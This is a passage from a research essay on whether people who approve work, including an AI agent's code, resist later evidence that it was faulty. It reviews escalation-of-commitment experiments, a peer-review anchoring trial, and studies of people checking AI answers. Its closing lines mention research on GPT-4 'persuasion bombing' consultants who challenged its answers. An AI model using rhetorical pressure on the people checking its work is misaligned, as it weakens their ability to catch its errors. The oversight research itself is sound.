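where $r_i$ is the participant's average rating of report $i$, $n_i$ is the neutral readers' rating, and $s_i$ is +1 for a report that favours reinvesting and −1 for one that opposes it. Someone who rates favourable reports half a point higher than the neutral readers, and critical reports half a point lower, scores 0.5. Someone who read two of each and was equally generous to all four scores zero.

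Choosers averaged 0.40 on an eleven-point scale and inheritors averaged −0.01, a modest difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosers also reinvested more of the available €20 million, at €11.48 million compared with €8.66 million for inheritors.

Schultze and colleagues tested whether biased ratings helped explain why choosers reinvested more. When they added the evaluation bias to a model that predicted reinvestment from responsibility alone, the standardised coefficient for responsibility fell from 0.31 to 0.21, so the ratings accounted for about a third of the effect. However, choosers could in principle have decided to reinvest first and adjusted their ratings to fit.

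Experiment 4 tested that possibility by varying the quality of the arguments in the reports. All 204 participants received two reports for reinvesting and two against. One of the poor reports claimed that the dollar was largely tied to the Argentine peso and that the Mongolian and Tibetan markets had not boosted exports. Of the participants who received both good and poor reports, 85% rated the good ones higher.

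The quality of the reports also affected how much people reinvested. Stronger arguments for reinvesting raised the average from €7.50 million to €9.76 million, and stronger arguments against lowered it from €9.65 million to €7.73 million. If people had used the ratings only to excuse a decision they had already made, report quality should have had little effect. This shows that people used the reports, but it doesn't prove that choosers spent more than others did because they favoured one side more.

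| Experiment | What participants read before reinvesting | Choosers' reinvestment (€ million) | Inheritors' reinvestment (€ million) | Evaluation bias, choosers and inheritors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, although they had requested information | 3.74 of 8 | 3.60 of 8 | – |
| 2 | Up to six of 12 reports | 10.00 of 20 | 8.56 of 20 | – |
| 3 | Four of eight reports | 11.48 of 20 | 8.66 of 20 | 0.40 and −0.01 |
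| 4 | Two reports for and two against | 10.05 of 20 | 7.74 of 20 | 0.17 and −0.31 |

The table covers only people who saw bad results. The gap in evaluation bias was about the same in Experiments 3 and 4, but in Experiment 4 it came from the inheritors, who judged the case for reinvesting more harshly than the neutral readers did. Schultze and colleagues suggest that adding 0.22 to both groups' scores would restore the earlier pattern, because neutral readers had rated the critical reports 0.22 points higher. That correction seems to count the same difference twice, since the bias score already subtracts the neutral ratings. The comparison is better read as showing a gap between the groups without establishing which one is biased, so a colleague who takes over the payment code could be too harsh on it.

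Stronger critical reports cut choosers' reinvestment by about €1.7 million and inheritors' by about €2.0 million, and the researchers found no reliable difference between those reactions. Since choosers started from a higher figure, this looks more like higher prior odds, in the terms of Bayes' rule, than a much lower weight $w$ on bad news. However, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference in weight, and amounts in euros can't be converted into log odds.

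A manager supervising the developer at the online shop could miss the bias because the search for evidence would look fair. The developer could request the payment logs, customer complaints and test results for all three changes, and the manager would find nothing missing from that list. The bias would be in how credible the developer found each item, which the manager could detect only if someone else rated the same items.

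The timing of criticism may also matter. Schultze and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which participants read positive and negative comments on their choice before any losses arrived. They thought of arguments for the positive comments and against the negative ones, which made them persist longer once the losses began. A developer who has already argued against an AI critic's warning in order to approve the code might be harder to persuade when the same warning appears in the incident report.

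### Rating someone one has hired

Choosing a division is quite different from approving a piece of work. Two studies of performance appraisal are more similar to it, because people first accepted a candidate and later judged how well that person had done. In a 1982 laboratory study, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman found that people who had selected an applicant rated the applicant's poor performance more favourably than people who had played no part in the selection. Schoorman reported an effect in the same direction in a 1988 paper on supervisors who take part in hiring.

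These ratings measure opinion directly. Participants didn't have to invest more money, so a greater willingness to take risks can't explain the result as easily as it can in Staw's task. Neither study measured a later decision, such as whether to keep the employee.

The match with re-review is still imperfect, because a manager who rates an employee they chose is judging new work, while the developer is judging code they already approved. The manager is more like a team lead who picks an AI coding agent and later scores its output. Poor output would reflect on the lead's choice, but the lead never said that any particular piece of it was sound.

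### The preference objection

People who select an applicant usually like that applicant. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) argue in *Preference-based escalation* that such preferences explain the difference between choosers and inheritors. Choosers nearly always prefer the division they picked, while many inheritors would have picked the other one.

An invented example shows how this could produce Staw's result. Suppose that after bad results, people who prefer the consumer division give it $12 million and people who prefer the industrial division give the consumer division $8 million, whoever made the first decision. People who chose the consumer division all prefer it, so they average $12 million. If only half the people who inherited that choice prefer the consumer division, they average $10 million. The gap is $2 million, about the size of the gaps in the Göttingen experiments,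 even though making the first choice didn't affect how much anyone gave. Randomly assigning who chooses doesn't prevent this, because people who inherit a choice may still disagree with it.

In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that choosers preferred the chosen option more strongly than inheritors did, and that this preference predicted how much they reinvested and how long they persisted. When the researchers controlled for preference, responsibility had no additional effect. Inheritors who preferred the chosen option behaved much like choosers.

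Participants who inherited the earlier decision and agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it, which is a serious problem for calling the effect commitment. The usual defence would be that choosing a division makes people like it more, so adjusting for preference removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. But that doesn't explain why the inheritors reinvested, because they had made no choice that could strengthen their preference. Perhaps forming a private opinion commits people almost as firmly as acting on one, but this kind of commitment wouldn't depend on having approved the decision.

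The objection also changes how to read the later evaluation results. Schultze and colleagues expected choosers to rate the reports unevenly because choosers prefer their own option, and the analysis compared choosers with all inheritors as one group. The inheritors' average of −0.01 could mean that each of them was roughly neutral, or that half leaned 0.4 points one way and half leaned 0.4 points the other. Inheritors' scores varied slightly more than choosers' (standard deviations of 1.12 and 1.03), which is about what such a mixture would produce, but a difference that small could also be chance.

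In the payments case, the fair comparison is between the developer and a colleague who would have approved the same code. An experiment could make this comparison by using a change that almost every reviewer passes, as in the missing experiment described earlier. Staw's task can't, because its two divisions are so alike that neither is the obvious choice. If preference is the whole explanation, handing the review to someone else would help only when the new reviewer has a different opinion of the code. A colleague who liked the code from the start would defend it just as stubbornly as the developer.

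### Size and reliability

Where the effect appears, it is small to medium. Among people who had read the reports, the Göttingen choosers reinvested €1.4 million to €2.8 million more than inheritors, or 7 to 14% of the budget. The differences, calculated from the test statistics, are about 0.3 standard deviations in Experiment 2 and 0.6 in Experiments 3 and 4. The gap was smallest in the experiment where choosers faced the threat of publicity. The reputation account would predict the opposite, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

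Several attempts to reproduce Staw's result have failed. Staw had found the strongest effect among people who made the original choice and then saw bad results. Singer and Singer tested 96 people in that condition, and they reinvested 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study. Armstrong and colleagues used advertising and product design tasks in seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, participants reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. In five of the seven comparisons, people gave slightly more to the division that was doing well. These results cast doubt on the claim that bad news makes people invest more. But because everyone in both studies had made the original choice, the results don't show whether such people differ from those who inherit a choice.

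Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers did include inheritors when they repeated Staw's task in Polish for *Economics and Business Review* (2021). They analysed 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. Having made the first decision had no detectable effect on the second (p = 0.83), and bad news did not affect choosers differently from inheritors (p = 0.70). Both groups gave more to the more successful division. Scores on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking didn't predict who escalated.

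The study by Białek and colleagues is a stronger challenge than the earlier failures, but it has limits. Only half the participants saw bad results, so the most important comparison could have missed an effect as small as the one in Göttingen's Experiment 2. The survey had no attention checks, although the researchers removed people who finished implausibly fast or slowly. They also dropped the step in which choosers write down their reasons, arguing that writing improves memory for the material and so confounds the comparison. The Göttingen studies kept this step, which is part of the standard procedure. Dropping it could therefore explain the different results, though no one seems to have tested this by varying only the writing.

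More recent results are also mixed. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the first investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which fixed its methods in advance, reports "partial support" for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure (the Polish study), but omits the Singers' work and the Göttingen experiments of 2012.

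The broadest summary is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues that reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation. They found that people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, had already spent more money and time, were more confident, faced threats to their self-image or were closer to finishing the project. People with more experience and expertise also escalated more, so a senior developer may be no less likely to escalate than a junior one. People escalated less when they gathered more information or knew what else the money could buy. Public evaluation of the decision had little relationship with escalation, which is further evidence against the reputation account.

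The review also lists an expressed preference for the first option among the things that increase escalation. Averaging the studies doesn't separate this preference from responsibility, because most of them let choosers have the option they preferred. The review also came out before the Polish failure and the mixed results that followed. A reasonable estimate for the effect of commitment, after allowing for preference, is therefore smaller than the 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations found in Göttingen and may be close to zero.

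### From investments to approvals

Staw's participants decide where new money should go, while the developer has to decide whether the code caused the double charges. The report ratings in Göttingen are therefore a better guide to re-review than the amounts of money participants allocated, and those ratings come from two experiments at one university.

Staw's task also has no right answer. Participants can't tell from the accounts which division would earn more from the next $20 million, and in one of Armstrong's experiments 78 of 127 participants said they would have liked more information. Many gave sensible reasons for their decisions, such as splitting the money because the future was uncertain. So 64.8% differs from other people's answers, but nobody can show that it is a mistake. With AI work, researchers could plant a fault in the code and measure whether approvers miss it more often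 than fresh reviewers do.

The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 22, and had first heard of the company minutes earlier. Armstrong and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without business experience. Expertise could matter more in code review because an expert can reread the code and run it. The students could only judge how credible a report sounded, which leaves more room for bias.

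In other respects, the experiments may understate the problem. Inheritors quickly came to feel responsible for their division's future, rating their responsibility at 7.0 out of 10 in Experiment 3, compared with 8.5 for choosers. A colleague who first opens the payment code after an incident may feel much less attached to it. The two divisions were also so similar that the first choice was close to a guess, and bad results reflected little on the chooser's skill. A code reviewer is supposed to inspect the code carefully before approving it, so a fault found later suggests that the inspection was poor.

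Laboratory participants also had no control over what anyone else learned. Schultze and colleagues point out that managers may selectively give colleagues and superiors information that favours their own earlier decision. At the online shop, the developer who approved the change might also write the incident summary, and a fresh reviewer who relied on it would start from the evidence the developer had selected.

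## A randomised trial of expert reviewers revising their scores

Scientific peer review is closer to the developer's situation than investing is. An expert reads a finished piece of work, records a verdict, and later sees evidence that the verdict may have been wrong. At many computer science conferences, that evidence comes in the rebuttal, the authors' written reply to their reviews. Reviewers may then change their scores, but most don't, and authors often complain that a good rebuttal made no difference.

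*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that tested whether reviewers anchor on their first scores and so adjust them too little.

### One paper with two versions of a figure

The 108 participants were PhD students or PhD holders with a recent publication in computer science. In a 30-minute video call, each reviewed the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The experimenters said they were studying how new media, such as animations, affect reviews.

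The paper's main result was in an animated figure. For the 54 people in the control group, the animation played properly and showed the tool scoring 2.63 out of 5, against a baseline of 2.21. For the other 54, it was stuck on its first frame, which showed the tool scoring only 2.23. Reviewers gave the paper an Overall score from 1 to 10 and scored it from 1 to 4 in five categories. One category, Evaluation, covers how well the evidence supports the conclusions, so the frozen figure should have lowered that score most.

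The review form also asked for comments on any animated figures. Participants who saw the frozen version usually answered "N/A". The experimenter then acted confused, secretly switched the website to the working version, suggested reloading the page, and asked them to edit their review. No participant worked out that the study was about re-reviewing.

This deception solved two problems that are unavoidable at real conferences. A rebuttal answers one reviewer's objections, so nobody can show it to a reviewer who never raised them. Reviewers may also mark authors down for a mistake even after the authors fix it. In the trial, the fault was technical and the correction was the same for everyone. Both groups had seen the same paper by the end, so the control group served as fresh reviewers.

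### What the reviewers did

Liu and colleagues compared the groups with the Vargha-Delaney $A$ statistic. Take one score at random from the control group and one from the other group. $A$ is the probability that the control score is higher, counting a tie as half:

$$A = \frac{1}{n_C\, n_R}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S(C_i, R_j), \qquad S = 1 \text{ if } C_i > R_j,\; \tfrac12 \text{ if equal},\; 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

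If three control reviewers give 5, 6 and 8 and three others revise their scores to 5, 6 and 6, there are nine pairings. The control score is higher in four and tied in three. Each tie counts as half a win, so the control group wins 5.5 of the nine and $A$ is 0.61. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. Anchoring would push $A$ above 0.5, because the revised scores would stay too close to the low first scores.

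| Score | First average | Revised average | Control average | $A$, control against first | $A$, control against revised (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.59 | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.61) |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59) |

The frozen figure clearly lowered reviewers' first Evaluation scores (p = 0.0096), but its effect on their first Overall scores was less clear (p = 0.058). After the correction, both scores were close to the control group's (p = 0.61 for each), so the trial found no evidence of anchoring.

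Liu and colleagues had preregistered a comparison of average Overall scores. They switched to $A$ because the steps on the review form are not evenly spaced, and added the Evaluation category because the figure mattered there. The switch doesn't seem to have created the null result, since the average Overall scores differ by only 0.13 points.

One exploratory result points in the opposite direction. Among reviewers who said they were unsure of their judgment, revised scores averaged 5.62 and control scores 6.15 ($A$ = 0.63). Confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. In Luu and Stocker's visual experiments, too, people's first answers influenced their later ones most when they were least certain. But each group in the trial had only 13 unsure reviewers, and the interval for $A$ runs from 0.42 to 0.83.

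### Why few changed scores don't show bias

More than half the reviewers who saw the frozen figure, 28 of 54, changed no scores after the correction. Only 15 changed their Overall score, nine by one point and six by two. Those 15 changes closed three-quarters of the gap in Overall scores, because the frozen figure had lowered the paper's score by only about half a point on average. Without a control group to show how small the gap was, an observer might have called the other reviewers stubborn.

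Conference records have no such control group. They show how often reviewers changed their scores, but not how often they should have.

| Conference | Reviews with a changed score | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% | – | – |
| ACL 2018 | 12.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| ICLR 2024 | 18.7% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | 24.5% | 23.1% | 1.4% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 29.7% | – | – |

These are all large conferences on machine learning or language processing. The NeurIPS figure comes from *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017), the ACL figures from *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019), and the ICLR counts from *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025). *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) found that most changes at EMNLP were of half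 a point. Conferences use different scales, and a finer scale can record smaller changes of opinion, so the rise over the years doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become more flexible.

A reviewer may reasonably keep a score because the rebuttal contains nothing new or improves the paper by less than one step on the scale. Other reviewers may keep theirs because they aren't paying attention. Kargaran and colleagues report that at ICLR 2025, reviewers joined the discussion in 87% of the cases where they raised a score and in 39% of those where they kept it. Shah and colleagues suggest requiring every reviewer to either change or confirm their score at the end, which would at least distinguish reviewers who decided to keep a score from those who never reconsidered it.

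Frequent changes wouldn't prove that reviewers are open-minded either. In *Rebutting Rebuttals*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, Dershowitz and Verma note that 8% of ACL 2018 reviews changed score even when the authors had sent no rebuttal. Reviewers at that stage can also see each other's scores, and Gao and colleagues found that a reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores.

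Some of this movement could make decisions worse. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) simulated a conference in which reviewers changed their scores as often and in the same pattern as at ICLR 2025, but learned nothing new about the papers. The reviewers agreed more afterwards, but the share of selected papers that truly belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. A developer who withdraws an approval because two colleagues dislike the code may likewise be conforming, and could be wrong to withdraw it.

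### How large a bias the trial could have missed

Liu and colleagues planned for at least 100 participants and optimistically expected to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the Overall score. They estimated reviewer disagreement from ICLR 2022, where the variance among a paper's scores averaged 1.53. With that variance, the standard formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.6 points for 100 people. Their own participants disagreed more, with variances of 2.53 for revised scores and 2.00 for control scores.

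With 54 people per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference in averages that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was

$$(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2.53 + 2.00}{54}} \approx 0.72 \text{ points}$$

or 0.48 standard deviations. The evaluation bias that Schultze and colleagues found among people responsible for a failing investment was about 0.4. If reviewers had a bias that large, the trial had only about a 63% chance of finding it. The measured gap of 0.13 points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.70, and the upper end is nearly half a standard deviation. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the escalation experiments.

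The Overall score was also a weak test of anchoring. Even if nobody had revised it, the groups would have differed by just 0.52 points, less than the trial could reliably detect. The Evaluation category is a better test. If nobody had revised that score, $A$ would have stayed at about 0.64, outside the interval for the revised scores. Reviewers clearly responded to the correction, but the data don't rule out that they revised their scores only half as far as they should have.

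### Differences from approved AI work

Even a much larger trial of this kind would leave most of the developer's problem untested, because the working animation replaced the frozen one outright and left participants little to dispute. Under Bayes' rule, evidence of a million to one that gets only half its proper weight on a log scale still counts as a thousand to one, which is enough to change almost anyone's mind. The incident report at the online shop was evidence of only 12 to 1, and halving its weight left the developer thinking that the code was probably fine.

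Participants also had no mistake to defend, since they had judged the frozen figure correctly and the experimenter blamed the web page. Self-justification therefore gives no reason to expect a bias here. Concern for reputation gives little reason, since the only person watching had just asked them to edit the review. They had also built nothing on their first scores, so revising took them a few minutes at most, whereas the developer's team stands to lose two days of work. These three explanations would therefore predict a null result. The result is mainly evidence against simple anchoring on an earlier number. It also counts slightly against the idea that people treat their earlier verdict as a fact, though participants had just learned that theirs rested on a broken figure.

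Another difference is that participants had been too harsh and had to become more generous, while someone who approved faulty code has to become harsher. Conference reviewers seem to find it much easier to become more generous. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR 2025 reviewers later raised 51% of scores that were more than 2.5 points below those of the paper's other reviewers, and lowered 5% of scores that were at least 2.5 points above them.

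This could mean that people hate to withdraw approval, but a simpler explanation is that a rebuttal argues only in the paper's favour, so, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, reviewers who honestly change their minds will mostly raise their scores. In the ACL 2018 records, reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them, and Dershowitz and Verma presume that many of the drops of two points or more followed the discovery of a serious flaw. An incident report is more like that discovery than like a rebuttal. Still, no trial has tested whether experts who scored a paper too highly lower their scores as far as they should.

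### A direct test on AI work

The missing experiment on AI work could borrow the trial's design and add a group who see someone else's approval. With the same agent-written change, test results and reading time for everyone, researchers would assign each person at random to one of three groups:

1. In the own-approval group, participants decide whether to approve the change, and the researchers record the decision under their name.
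2. In the other-approval group, participants learn that another reviewer has approved the change, and make no decision themselves.
3. In the no-approval group, participants answer a factual question about the change, such as which functions it alters, and hear of no approval.

Everyone then receives the same incident report. If only the first group resists it, their resistance comes from having personally approved the work. If the first two groups resist it equally, people are probably treating any recorded approval as a fact.

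Both comparisons have precedents. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people made an intermediate choice on only some trials, and gave less weight to later evidence after choosing. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* compared people's own first investments with ones a computer had assigned. People were more likely to keep investing after their own decisions, even when they knew the computer's decision had been the best available. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for preference, which is evidence against Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' view that preference explains the whole effect.

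For the study to work, the report should be convincing but open to doubt, perhaps 10 or 15 to 1 in the judgment of neutral readers, so that the researchers could see whether participants discounted it. Some versions of the code should contain the fault and others not, to show whether approvers are too lenient or fresh reviewers too harsh. Participants shouldn't write reasons for their verdicts, since writing arguments can persuade the writer. Before the report arrives, the researchers also shouldn't ask participants how likely the code is to be sound, because answering would commit the no-approval group to an opinion too. A separate group could provide those estimates as a baseline.

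Participants would then answer three questions: how likely it is that the change caused the fault, how credible and relevant the report is, and whether to revert the change. The second question would repeat the Göttingen measure of evaluation bias on AI work. Asking the first and third questions separately would reveal any effect of loss framing.

The Göttingen gap in evaluation bias, a standardised difference $d$ of 0.38, also gives a target for the sample size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is

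$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.38^2} \approx 109$$

That makes 327 people, about three times as many as Liu and colleagues recruited. Paying each participant $20, as they did, would cost about $6,500, though professional developers would probably cost more.

Some people in the first group will reject the change, and dropping them would leave only the more lenient reviewers in that group. The analysis should therefore keep everyone in their assigned group, which dilutes the effect and increases the number of people needed. If 90% approve the change, each group needs about 135 people. If the true bias is half the Göttingen figure, which is plausible given the failed replications of Staw's experiment, each group needs about 435.

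Giving each participant several code changes, and randomising separately for each change, would reduce these numbers. But after two or three incident reports, participants would start to expect a fault in everything they approved, so the first change each person sees would still provide the cleanest evidence.

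## Experiments in which people check AI answers

Several experiments have measured how people judge AI work, but none assigned participants to approve it first. In the experiment closest to the developer's situation, by Recchia and colleagues, participants rated an AI's answer, looked for evidence about it, and then rated it again.

### An early success and a doubt about it

Recchia and colleagues were following up a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people question an AI model before answering hard multiple-choice questions. These people did better than either people alone or the model alone. It looked as if people could use such questioning to supervise a model that knew more than they did.

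Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the study with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination explained the success, longer conversations should have gone with better answers. But hard questions also take longer to discuss, so these figures don't prove that questioning the model did harm.

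Recchia and colleagues suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering from their own knowledge when they had any and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy involves no checking, and it works as long as people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that has shrunk a great deal since 2022.

### Four hard questions and a chatbot

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose 192 two-option questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, the model participants would consult, had answered exactly three-quarters of them correctly. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, including one that the model had answered wrongly. Participants gave a probability for each option, questioned the model, and then gave new probabilities. The instructions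 said that the model was usually right but not always.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

Participants did much worse when the model's original answer was wrong. They ended up right in 72 of those 192 cases, or 38%, which, given the average, implies about 82% when the model was right. Not all 72 successes came from checking, because in 20 of them the model argued for the correct option during the conversation. In 40 others, or about one in five of the 192 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways.

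Half the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They moved toward the model's answer by 1.07 in log odds, compared with 1.60 for the other half. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% after reading the arguments and at 83% without them. Readers of both arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. The readers' overall accuracy was not reliably better (73% against 69%), and their probability estimates were somewhat less accurate. The model was right three times in four, so making people doubt it more also makes them more likely to reject correct answers.

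### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study had nothing but the model to check the model with. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, this time with access to the internet. GPT-4 supplied the AI answers, and 36 of the 48 were correct. For each question, participants recorded a probability three times:

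1. before seeing the AI's answer
2. after reading the answer and the reasoning behind it
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, without using other AI tools.

Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The guidance didn't help, since people who had it got 73% right and people without it got 74%. Specialists later looked at the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

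Recchia and colleagues recruited another ten people to do the research without seeing any AI answers, and this group scored 73%. The AI's answers therefore didn't obviously improve accuracy, but they seem to have made people's answers much more alike. Scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in this group and only 4 points among people who saw the AI's answer without the guidance. If equally able people had answered independently, each with a 74% chance of getting any question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests that people who saw the AI's answer without the guidance mostly gave the same answers, presumably the AI's.

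Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results suggest that showing a second reviewer the first verdict may stop the best reviewers from finding what everyone else missed, even if it helps the worst ones improve.

### How far people moved toward wrong answers

Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues graph this rise without giving the values, but readers can estimate it roughly from other results in the paper.

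Let $r$ be the total rise in log odds, from the first rating to the last, for AI answers that were right, and $w$ the rise for AI answers that were wrong. Among people without the guidance, the log odds of the *correct* option rose by 1.17 on average. Three-quarters of the AI's answers were right, and moving toward a wrong one means moving away from the correct option. A regression in the paper puts the difference between $r$ and $w$ at 0.72. Together,

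$$0.75\,r - 0.25\,w = 1.17, \qquad r - w = 0.72$$

which gives $r \approx 1.98$ and $w \approx 1.26$. The same calculation for people with the guidance gives $w \approx 1.25$. That fits the paper's finding that both groups moved equally far toward wrong answers.

Separating the effect of reading the AI's answers from the effect of research requires assuming that people who had only read the answers couldn't tell which were right. The research stage raised the log odds of the correct option by about 0.77, so reading must have raised them by the remaining 0.40. Reading would have done so if it moved people 0.80 toward every AI answer. This leaves about 0.46 as the effect of research on wrong answers. If people were already warier of the wrong answers when they read them, the effect of research was larger.

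For a participant who began undecided, these estimates correspond to the following probabilities that the AI was right:

| AI's answer | Before seeing it | After reading it | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Wrong | 50% | 69% | 78% |

Checking helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, opening a ten-point gap in confidence between the two. But people were still more confident in a wrong answer after checking it than before.

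### When a search finds nothing

Research can mislead anyone on a particular question. Over many wrong answers, though, someone who understood the evidence would move away from them on average. If $e$ stands for whatever a search turns up, the average change in log odds for a wrong answer is

$$\sum_e P(e \mid \text{wrong}) \,\log \frac{P(e \mid \text{right})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}$$

and this can never be above zero. The rise of roughly 0.46 therefore suggests that participants misjudged what their evidence was worth. Only 12 questions had wrong answers, so a few with unusually misleading search results could have had a large influence.

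Recchia and colleagues report that participants often made the mistake of becoming more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote in their explanation that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a non-lawyer is 75% confident in a legal answer and searches for contradictions. If they would find none 95% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, finding none should raise their confidence to only 78%. If they wrongly believe they would find none for just 30% of wrong answers, their confidence will rise to 90%.

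The developer could make the same mistake after the double charges. Reading server logs for an hour and finding no evidence against the retry code feels thorough, but the logs may not record the kind of fault that caused the problem. The developer should ask how often such a search would reveal a real fault.

### Deference or commitment

Of existing experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how people respond to evidence after endorsing an AI's answer, but it can't show that the endorsement had any effect. Everyone rated the AI's answer before researching it, so there is no comparison group that did the research without rating the answer first. Simple deference to the AI would produce the same results. One participant couldn't understand the legal question even after researching it, and went with the AI because it was usually right. That person would probably have done the same without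 an earlier rating.

The second rating was also a weaker endorsement than an approval. Participants gave it in private, nobody acted on it, and the instructions encouraged them to move the slider whenever they learned something important. These conditions would have done little to trigger self-justification, concern for reputation or loss framing. A real approval might therefore have a larger effect than anything in this experiment.

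Participants recorded their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, yet still moved a long way toward it. This is some evidence against the idea that people stick to their first answer. But many participants were close to guessing, and a developer who has read the code has better reasons for a first opinion.

Confidence in wrong answers rose during the research even among the last 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias might be weaker among experts, who find it easier to evaluate an answer.

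The experiment would become a test of commitment if a random half of the participants had to accept or reject the AI's answer before starting their research.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Recchia's participants could change their minds by moving a slider, but reversing an approval usually takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra work makes people less willing to reject an AI's suggestion.

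The 2,784 participants each saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a random half also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect. The researchers scored accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

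People who had to type corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people want stronger grounds before rejecting a figure.

In an office, reluctance to take on extra work could also be mistaken for commitment bias. If the retry code turns out to be faulty, the developer who approved it may have to spend the weekend replacing it, while a colleague reviewing the incident only has to record the verdict. The developer could be more reluctant to blame the code for that reason alone. A fair comparison would give both of them the same amount of work after the same verdict.

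About 1,230 of the participants in *Bias in the Loop* had completed a survey on AI and automation at least a week before the experiment. Those with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. These findings are correlational, because attitudes can't be randomly assigned.

The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 15%. If four in seven figures are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is slightly more accurate, at 72% against 71%. If only one in 20 is wrong, the enthusiast is more accurate, at 84% against 75%. The sceptic still catches more errors, which matters more than overall accuracy when a missed error means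 charging customers twice.

People who like AI are probably more likely both to approve an agent's code and to excuse its faults later, which is another reason to randomise who approves the code.

In the same experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy, and it made almost no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The second result is mild evidence against the idea that a few correct figures make reviewers careless, but three may be too few to create a habit.

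The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. A fault in payment retries is more like the last kind, because each line can look normal while the code as a whole does the wrong thing. If reviewers miss such a fault because they don't understand the system, a second review won't necessarily help, even if they aren't committed to their first verdict.

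### When the model argues back

The developer could also ask the agent whether its change caused the double charges. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of professionals who challenged a model this way. The researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, so the 72 are probably those who tried to check the model's answers.

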